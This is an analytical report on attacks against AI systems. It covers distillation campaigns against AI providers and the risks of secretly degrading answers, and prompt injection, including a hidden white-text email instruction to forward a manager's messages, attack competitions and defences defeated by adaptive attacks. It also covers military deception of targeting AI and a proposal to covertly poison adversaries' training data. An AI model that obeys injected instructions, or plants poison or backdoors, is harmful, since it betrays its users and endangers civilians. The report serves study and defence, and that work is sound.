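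OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the campaign's first activity to the start of July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, about four each, and then traced related activity to over 15,000 users. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July and closed a route for replaying other users' encrypted reasoning. It did not establish how many of the attempts succeeded. It linked a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out.

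The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. The agencies have since asserted that it trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations made by US officials in the spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

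### An attack or a breach of contract

Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, describing this kind of distillation as theft. The opposing view is that a customer who trains a rival model on answers it paid for has only broken the terms of service, and the provider can respond by closing the account or suing.

Alperovitch's side has the better case on hidden reasoning. Providers encrypt or withhold it so that customers can't read it. Anyone who gets a model to write it out has obtained confidential information, even if the terms of service don't mention training. Doing so easily fits the statute's phrase "extract information".

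Training on a model's ordinary answers against its owner's wishes looks mainly like a breach of contract and is harder to class as counter-AI. A model's abilities aren't secret in the way a password is, because every customer sees the model use them. US trade-secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn how a product works. A provider has a stronger claim to confidentiality if its terms forbid copying, but not all terms do. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lets customers select models whose owners allow training on the outputs.

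Other complaints about the campaigns are serious but don't settle this question. Anthropic describes resellers that open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, which is fraud whatever the buyers use the access for. SenseTime, by contrast, is said to have bought logged conversations from data vendors, so it did not have to query Claude or deceive Anthropic to get that material.

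The harm a distilled copy can do doesn't show that distillation breaches confidentiality, because a model that its owner gave away could do the same harm. There are still reasons to stop distillation. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber weapons even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each distilled generation locks in gains for China just as AI may start to accelerate its own development. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* stresses that US developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission, but a developer that did so can still have secrets of its own.

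### When the suspicion is wrong

Secretly giving bad answers to someone distilling a model looks like fair self-defence if distillation is an attack, but if it is a breach of contract, the provider is charging for a service while secretly supplying a worse one. In either case, some innocent customers will also get worse answers.

Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, 3 million of them from a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak, and alters its answer whenever a detector flags an exchange. If the detector catches 90% of the campaign's exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the provider will alter 2.7 million answers correctly and 970,000 by mistake, so about a quarter of the altered answers will go to users outside the campaign. After the campaign ends, the detector will still flag about a million exchanges a day, all by mistake, until someone adjusts it.

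People whose work resembles distillation are most at risk of being mistaken for attackers. A company that uses a model to sort documents overnight doesn't query it in the pattern a person would, and a start-up may hit its usage limit on its first day. Safety researchers send thousands of similar questions to measure what a model can do. If the provider secretly switches them to a weaker model, they may wrongly report that the original lacks a dangerous ability. The agencies therefore advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

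Altering answers to suspected distillers can harm other users even when the suspicion is correct. One reseller network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own users' questions to Claude, an altered answer would have reached someone who didn't know Claude was involved. One of those users was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company.

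Customers who lose their accounts know it and can appeal, but those who get subtly worse code may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. Secretly altering answers may work least well on distillers, its intended targets, because the agencies say distillers already test answers for signs of tampering.

Some countermeasures harm innocent customers much less. A provider can change the style of a correct answer, or the steps used to reach it, and the answer remains usable. Claude now gives everyone a summary of its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training without Anthropic having to guess who is a distiller. It also makes the reasoning harder for honest customers to check. Anthropic can also make suspicious accounts verify their identity, and it bans those that fail. Most customers flagged by mistake lose a few minutes and some privacy. Providers would do better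 to start with such a check and keep altered answers for campaigns they have confirmed.

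## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a language model reads

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions for a language model to read. This works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. When an assistant summarises an email, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into a single sequence of tokens. The model bases its answer on the whole sequence.

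Developers put markers between the parts of a language model's input and train the model to treat them differently, but the markers are just more tokens, and nothing enforces the boundary. Database developers solved a similar problem by having the software accept commands and data separately, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command. Developers can't isolate a language model from an email this way, because its summary has to depend on what the email says.

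The boundary between information and instructions is also hard to define. "Please send Maria the budget" is information if the user asked for a summary of her mail, but an instruction if she asked the assistant to deal with it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) describes a car dealership's chatbot that someone manipulated into selling a luxury vehicle for $1. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, file or email and waits for somebody else's assistant to read them. The victim is usually the assistant's user, who was using it normally and may never see the planted text.

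Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Collard equates it with direct injection, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say that a jailbreak defeats the intentions of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats those of the user. The dealership's customer doesn't fit neatly into either category, since he was the user and defeated the intentions of the business that deployed the chatbot.

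A jailbreaker usually asks for something that the model should refuse anyone, but an injected request to forward an email would be proper if it came from the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to stop injection, because the model has to identify who made the request.

### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose a manager lets an AI assistant read her mailbox and send messages for her, and asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last month's internal messages to an outside address. Anthropic uses much the same example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the new model's abilities and safety tests.

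The software passes the newsletter to the model along with the rest of the mail. If the attack works, the model treats the hidden line as part of its task and writes a request to send the messages. The software confirms that the assistant has permission to send mail and sends the messages. The model then writes an ordinary summary, which is all the manager sees.

The hidden line could cause a data leak only because the model had permission to send mail. Without that permission, it could at worst have put a wrong sentence in the summary. The mail software could have prevented the leak by holding any message to an address the manager hadn't approved until she approved it. Ordinary code would check the address, so this restriction would work even if the attacker had completely fooled the model.

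The restriction has to cover every way data could leave the mailbox. For example, if the assistant can display pictures from the web, it may be able to leak text by putting it in a picture's address. Collard cites EchoLeak, a flaw in AI office software that could let hidden instructions in an email extract sensitive documents without the user clicking on anything. She calls it devastating but doesn't name any victims.

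Other attacks cause harm without sending data anywhere. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a fake marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user misses the deadline.

In the forwarding attack, the mail server is the statute's "adjacent system". It contains no AI. It receives a valid request from a program with permission to make one, and nobody has broken into the server or stolen a password.

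People have begun planting such instructions on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches for them by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Many of the instructions they found were pranks, such as one telling an agent to "tweet like a bird", but others were meant to make an agent steal passwords for software services, delete files or make a PayPal payment. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and finding an instruction on a page doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

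### An attack that needs no gradient

Like evasion, prompt injection targets a finished model. But an attacker can write an injection in ordinary language without computing anything. Computing an attack works rather badly on text, because small changes in wording can shift the output unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient method makes 256,000 queries to the model (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a suffix of just 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

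Injection also has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The attacker can write a whole page, and the page doesn't have to resemble anything that was there before. Randomized smoothing guarantees cover every change up to a certain size, so a similar guarantee would be of little use against a hostile email.

### Evidence from public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The 44 simulated settings included a medical assistant that was supposed to protect other patients' records. Automated judges assessed the attacks, and human experts handled appeals. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

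Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. These rates are high partly because a participant could make many attempts in one session, and only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. Participants also chose their own methods and targets, so the competition isn't a controlled comparison of direct and indirect attacks.

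Attackers could often reuse attacks that had worked. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attempt made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all of them.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up that allowed only indirect attacks and, in most scenarios, required the agent's final answer to conceal what had happened. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's rate stayed roughly constant throughout, so participants were not running out of attacks.

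The organisers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to induce, while a real attacker usually has to guess both. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An expert with the same information could well exceed the average.

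An injection can also do damage without taking control of an agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents based on a range of mostly older models, and an AI judge rated 19.6% of the attacks successful on average. The attacks also made agents worse at their assigned work. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 77.5% of its tasks normally and 62.6% under attack.

### Twelve defences that failed

Many published defences looked almost perfect because their designers had tested them on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tailored their attacks to each of the 12 defences they tested, two of which were mainly against jailbreaks.

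Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed hostile text, tested it on the defended model, scored the result and used the best attempts to write better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts. In another, training adjusted the attacking model's parameters to make successful attacks more likely. The researchers also used gradients and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

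The table gives examples of each type of defence against injection.

| Type of defence | Example | Success rate before | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that stresses the user's request | Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| A separate model that detects injections | PIGuard | not given | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

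Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. PIGuard did best of the four detectors. Some successful injections looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless messages.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded every time. A defence can therefore survive an automated test and still be easy for someone to break. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the program, because it compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

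The researchers gave themselves ample computing power and, for the detectors, access to confidence scores that a real attacker might not see. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often attacks succeed in daily use. But they are good evidence that the original near-zero rates resulted from weak tests, as with earlier defences for image classifiers. All 12 defences relied on influencing or checking a model's behaviour, however, and the study didn't test systems in which ordinary code limits what the model can do.

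### Attack rates in 2026 system cards

Newer models resist known injections much better. Gray Swan has repeated its competitions several times and now maintains a benchmark of attacks collected in them, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported a 1.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

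Scores from different months aren't comparable, even for the same model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July figures of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September these had risen to 4.8% and 27.0%, probably because Gray Swan had updated its attacks rather than because the models had got worse.

The choice of attacker matters even more. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, Shade, and trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios it would attack, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows Anthropic's results for three models with extended reasoning on. Probes are an extra safeguard that inspects incoming text for injections.

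| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of known attacks, success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Shade, original version, share of attempts | 9.3% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Shade, stronger version, share of attempts | 56.9% | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| Shade, stronger version, with probes | 12.8% | 18.2% | 34.1% |

Even with probes in place, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and points out that real attackers can't usually practise on their exact target or make hundreds of attempts unnoticed.

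Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard diverts requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, and it diverted about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. However, the safeguard may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

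Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026 without safeguards, resisted every attack in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the average must combine scenarios that resisted repeated attack with others that failed quickly. In September's screen-based test, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1.

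### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

A developer can train a model on documents that contain planted instructions and reward it for still carrying out the user's request. This is adversarial training with no limit on what text the attacker can add. No program can search every possible text for the most effective attack, so the developer has to train the model on the best attacks available.

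OpenAI generates them with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, which also uses GPT-Red, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but the gap suggests that part of the gain applies only to the kind of attacker used in training.

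More training examples don't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Training lowers the success rate of prompt injection but doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Willison (2026) describes a public test of an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret failed. If future attempts were like those, the success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But that estimate doesn't apply to an attacker with a new idea, and Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

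The loss in usefulness is fairly small, because a trained model can still read anything and use all its tools. But it may ignore instructions that the user wanted it to follow, such as the steps in an installation guide.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

The alternative is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model and to design the system so that a fooled model can't trigger a harmful action. Holding the manager's outgoing mail for approval is a simple example.

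A more thorough design uses two models. One receives only the manager's request and writes a plan to fetch the new messages, summarise them and show her the summary. The other reads the messages but has no tools, so it can only return text. Ordinary code carries out the plan. The hidden line in the newsletter can still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that sends mail. The code can also record where each piece of information came from and block private text from being sent to an address from a stranger's message.

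This gives a guarantee, but only for the actions the rules cover and only if the code is correct. Within those limits, it holds no matter how cleverly the attacker writes. The summary can still be false, and the manager can still approve a bad request.

The drawback is that the assistant can do less by itself. If the manager says "Read Ben's email and do what he asks", the right plan depends on the email, so a system that fixes its plan in advance can't comply. If she asks it to send an agenda to everyone Ben lists, the addresses come from his message, so she has to approve them. Someone who approves thirty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

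Some safeguards resemble this design but still depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests without planted attacks, the policy reduced unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, whereas code that blocked every unapproved transaction would have reduced them to zero.

Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, which requires less effort from the user than constant approvals. None of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in a web browser succeeded with auto mode on, compared with 29 with the safeguards off. But the attackers had developed their injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode. An attacker who did adapt them might succeed more often, since the classifier is also a model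 that someone can try to fool. For payments, deletions and messages to strangers, a fixed rule in code is worth the inconvenience.

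## Deceiving an enemy's AI in war

Armed forces that use AI to find targets also want to mislead the AI their enemies use to find them. Most published work on counter-AI is about defence, but Chinese military writers openly discuss attacking an enemy's AI, and a US Army lawyer has argued for carrying out such attacks in secret.

### China's "counter-AI warfare"

In May 2025, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, argued that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time (Graham and Singer, *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, Defense One, 2025).

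Attacks on data can disguise a vehicle with coatings and emitters that give it the radar, heat or even engine-vibration signature of a different vehicle. Units can also feed junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots or send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power include missile strikes and hacking against data centres, and flooding an area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity on it. The Chinese term is broader than the American statute's because it covers attacks such as bombing a data centre, which requires no knowledge of the AI inside.

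The PLA also wants its own officers to notice when their AI is wrong. Its newspaper warned in April 2025 that commanders could come to depend on the technology. The proposed remedy is to add deception to simulations and war games, so that instructors can see when an officer overrides a bad recommendation and why.

The evidence that the PLA can do all this is weaker. Graham and Singer describe a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red side planted decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This deceived the Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue revealed its own positions by firing and lost more than half its fire units. But a good decoy gun can also fool a human gunner, and the explanation for Blue's defeat comes from the winning commander.

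Some of the other activity Graham and Singer cite is defensive. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment made its pilots sort real targets from fake ones, and a 2024 study designed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys. Chinese companies sell camouflage against radar and infrared sensors, and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, which would be useful even against an enemy without AI. RealAI sells software that tests a customer's model by generating inputs to fool it. They point out that makers of such tools also learn how to attack an opponent's models, though the same is true of any company that tests AI. None of this establishes that the PLA can fool a particular American system, and the best evidence either way would presumably be secret.

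### Tyres, painted aircraft and striped trucks

From about August 2023, Russian crews laid tyres over the wings of bombers at Engels-2 air base. Some observers thought the tyres were armour against drones. The War Zone, a defence news site, argued that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had begun receiving British and French cruise missiles that do this with infrared cameras.

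In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres on Russian aircraft a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane. The remarks quoted in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* don't mention Russian intentions or any missile that missed, so the article goes too far in presenting them as official confirmation of Russia's purpose.

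A person would easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so the tyres were probably meant to fool a machine, though it is less clear whether that machine used AI. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* proposes that tyres break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so defeat scene matching, a technique that cruise missiles used long before modern neural networks.

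Russia has also painted pictures of aircraft onto the ground. British military intelligence found them at an airfield in occupied Crimea and at least 12 other bases, according to The Washington Times (2024). The paintings may lure missiles, but they could equally mislead a person studying a satellite photograph, so traditional deception is enough to explain them.

The best evidence of an attempt to fool AI comes from photographs, which appeared in late May 2026, of Russian supply trucks painted with white stripes or swirls, wheels included. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, links the paint to drone strikes on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front, some by American-made Hornet drones that can attack vehicles using machine vision. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to a human observer.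 The paint makes sense only where software does most of the searching. Russian military bloggers give the same explanation, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*.

Some Ukrainian analysts argue that the paint makes little sense against machine vision, because the "dazzle" camouflage it resembles was designed in the First World War to confuse optical rangefinders aimed at ships. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that the stripes might still work, because a model that has never seen a striped truck may not recognise one.

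Newdick raises more serious doubts. The paint may not affect infrared cameras, and a drone's makers could train it to search for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. People also still fly most of these drones remotely, so an operator may recognise a truck that the software has missed. Chapple (2026), in *Zebra Trucks*, reports that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. None of these reports compares losses of striped and plain trucks.

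Deceptive paint could still be useful even if its effect is temporary. Moore worried that a force might spend six months retraining its model to account for the tyres on the wings, only for the enemy to put something else there the next day.

Many of the decoys in Ukraine have nothing to do with AI. Russia launches unarmed drones fitted with a lens that reflects radar strongly, so they look like armed ones. This works the same way whether a person or a program interprets the radar signal. The drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) proposes decoys designed to mislead the enemy's automated classifiers. He fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he acknowledges that he has seen deception work only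 on people.

Reports from the 2026 Iran war provide no better evidence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, an AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform. In March, social-media posts claimed that Israel and the United States had bombed pictures of aircraft painted on the ground, but Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?* notes that neither country had independently confirmed this. NDTV's Hindi-language site cites experts who say that ordinary paint could hardly have produced the heat and shadow visible in the Israeli video. Neither the Soha nor the NDTV report suggests that AI chose the targets.

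Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. This doesn't rule out deception, because a classifier that mistakes a painting for a jet is also performing as trained. But there is no good evidence here that Iran fooled Maven.

### RAND's feasibility study

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, helps explain why the attempts seen so far are so crude. In its scenario, American forces use AI to search for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, and the enemy tries to hide it by changing its appearance or its signals. The study excludes decoys. It also excludes attacks that alter data inside American networks, because an enemy with that much access could do more harm in other ways.

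The researchers first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small model that labelled 73% of ordinary test pictures correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method.

| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

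Zhang and colleagues list "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons such attacks are hard to mount, but in this test the attacker's ignorance barely protected the model. However, the attacker had the advantage of being able to change every pixel, and the pictures were so uniform that a stand-in model probably resembled the target closely.

In a more realistic outdoor test, a drone filmed a Jeep with printed patches from heights of up to 400 feet. The researchers designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors they wanted to fool. Patches inserted digitally into pictures reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones confused the detectors only up to about 100 feet, beyond which the camera could not resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against a surveillance aircraft at its usual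 distance.

They also calculate that a moving vehicle would be found even if its patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that the patch's success in each frame is independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in many, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

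In a simulated test against radar, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered the detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. Reflectors also appear as bright spots that attract closer inspection.

In the audio test, an enemy tried to disguise who was speaking. The identification model was right 82% of the time on normal recordings. A computed attack lowered its accuracy to 70%, adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison was unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software. But that attack also failed when the researchers sent it by radio, so the crude methods were still the practical choice.

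Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to American forces than academic research implies, and that cheaper methods often work better. Tyres and white paint fit this conclusion well, since they can be applied without computing a gradient. Later experiments mostly support it, including Shrestha and colleagues' printed roof decal and Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars.

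The conclusion is less reassuring now because RAND's scenario involved surveillance from far away, while an attack drone may fly close enough for a patch to work. The study also excluded decoys, so its conclusion doesn't cover the kind of trap that Red set at Zhurihe.

It also doesn't cover an enemy who gets into the network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study to warn that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but adds that hacking a system's AI component is often more practical for someone who already has access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks.

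### The case for poisoning an enemy's training data

Poisoning avoids the problem of distance. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the data that adversaries such as China and Russia use to train military AI. Articles of War is a blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, and Conti writes there in a personal capacity. His argument has five main premises:

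1. These adversaries increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, so making it err will weaken their forces.
2. American hackers or agents can get corrupted examples into the training data and past the owners' checks.
3. The United States can confine the resulting errors to military systems and to the situations it chooses.
4. The benefits outweigh the risks of retaliation and blame. Even an enemy who suspects poisoning will lose trust in its AI and fall back on slower human decisions.
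5. US law allows the president to authorise such an operation in peacetime as covert action, provided that Congress is notified.

The reliance on AI is plausible, but the PLA intends its officers to practise overriding bad recommendations, and officers who have done so would lose less when the AI fails.

**Access** is harder. Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the enemy's side would work best, but admits this is also the most difficult and dangerous route. As evidence that it is possible, he notes that China produces more AI talent than any other country and that over 90% of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there. But those who stay aren't working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of access to those laboratories.

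An outsider might have more success poisoning public data. Asser Institute's *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?* notes that some developers use open-source data without verifying its safety, and some outsource the labelling. Souly and colleagues' experiment with 250 documents suggests that a small amount of poison can sometimes be enough. The outsider still can't query a classified model to find out whether the poison reached it or survived later training, so a commander who relies on an untested backdoor to get trucks past enemy drones may lose the trucks.

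Poisoning data that is easy to reach makes the damage harder to control. Conti would spare systems that support civilian infrastructure and use triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Samuel White, a legal scholar, objects in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that civilian and military developers share and reuse data, so poison can spread to systems that nobody meant to attack and may be impossible to remove completely. The public data that is easiest to poison is also the most widely shared. Conti himself warns that American forces use such data too, so the United States could poison its own models. The case for using an insider is much stronger than the case for poisoning public collections, because an insider could confine the damage to one military system.

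Escalation gets too little attention. Conti presents poisoning as a way to weaken an enemy "without direct confrontation or overt escalation", but this holds only while the poisoning stays secret, and the United States can't control when the enemy finds out. A government that discovers one backdoor in its targeting system can't be sure there are no others, and during a crisis it might conclude that an attack is coming. Conti does expect adversaries to retaliate in kind. He considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on outside data, and concludes that it needs both offensive and defensive capabilities. That vulnerability is also a reason not to encourage poisoning, although American restraint wouldn't stop anyone else.

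Civilian deaths are the most serious risk. Conti expects that an enemy may keep using a corrupted system, and he counts the resulting delays and misfires as a benefit. But a misfire can kill civilians. He recognises that poisoning could cause physical destruction and calls for narrow triggers. He also warns that the enemy may blame the United States for any civilian harm.

The danger to civilians depends largely on which kind of error the poison causes. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military, and flags 90% of the military ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 45 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. A backdoor that makes it overlook half of those 45 doesn't directly endanger any more civilians. But if the drone's owners notice the missed targets and make it less selective, the share of civilian vehicles it flags might rise to 5%, or about 48 vehicles. A backdoor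 that makes the drone detect military trucks where there are none would endanger civilians from the start.

### Replies from the law of armed conflict

An operation authorised under American law can still be unlawful internationally. Conti applies the rules of war to poisoning as a matter of policy, including the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, but he doesn't think these rules are legally binding in peacetime. White agrees that they rarely apply when the poisoning happens. He considers this a serious gap, because harm that appears during a later war doesn't bring the earlier act under them.

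White turns to the Martens Clause, a provision that appeals to basic humanitarian principles in cases that treaties don't cover. Under the clause, a government would ask whether harm to civilians was foreseeable and whether anyone could reverse the poisoning. He acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, the clause too applies only in armed conflict, so his proposal gives governments a reason for restraint but not yet a clear rule.

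When one side in a war interferes with the other's weapon, it can be unclear which of them is legally the attacker. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026) that a state which takes complete control of an incoming missile and uses it against its owner has arguably become the attacker. He thinks merely deflecting the missile probably doesn't make the state an attacker, and he finds the cases in between difficult. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), proposes deciding such cases by whether harm was foreseeable. By that test, a pattern that makes a drone overlook a lorry would seldom count as an attack, but one that makes it mistake a bus for a lorry probably would.

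Some deceptions are unlawful no matter who counts as the attacker. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, prohibits perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing enemies by falsely leading them to trust that the law protects someone, then betraying that trust. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, Articles of War, 2026) applies this rule to machines, using a hypothetical convoy of robotic vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's AI classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches armed drones that kill the defenders.

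White and his co-authors argue that a false signal is perfidy if it makes a machine hold fire, though a strict reader might object that a classifier can't trust anyone and so can't be a victim of perfidy. If such signals were allowed, an army whose AI reliably spared ambulances would be easier to exploit and would have a reason to stop sparing them. They would apply the same rule to meaningless noise that an enemy's model classifies as a medical convoy. This seems right, since real ambulances are put at risk in both cases. Proving intent would be difficult, though, because a state could claim that its system had discovered the trick by itself.

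The same reasoning would cover some data poisoning. If an agent labelled pictures of American tanks as ambulances in an enemy's training data, and the tank crews later used that error to get close and kill, the operation would look like perfidy. Striped paint on a truck doesn't look like perfidy, because it doesn't falsely signal that the truck has legal protection.

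## How defensive guidance is drafted

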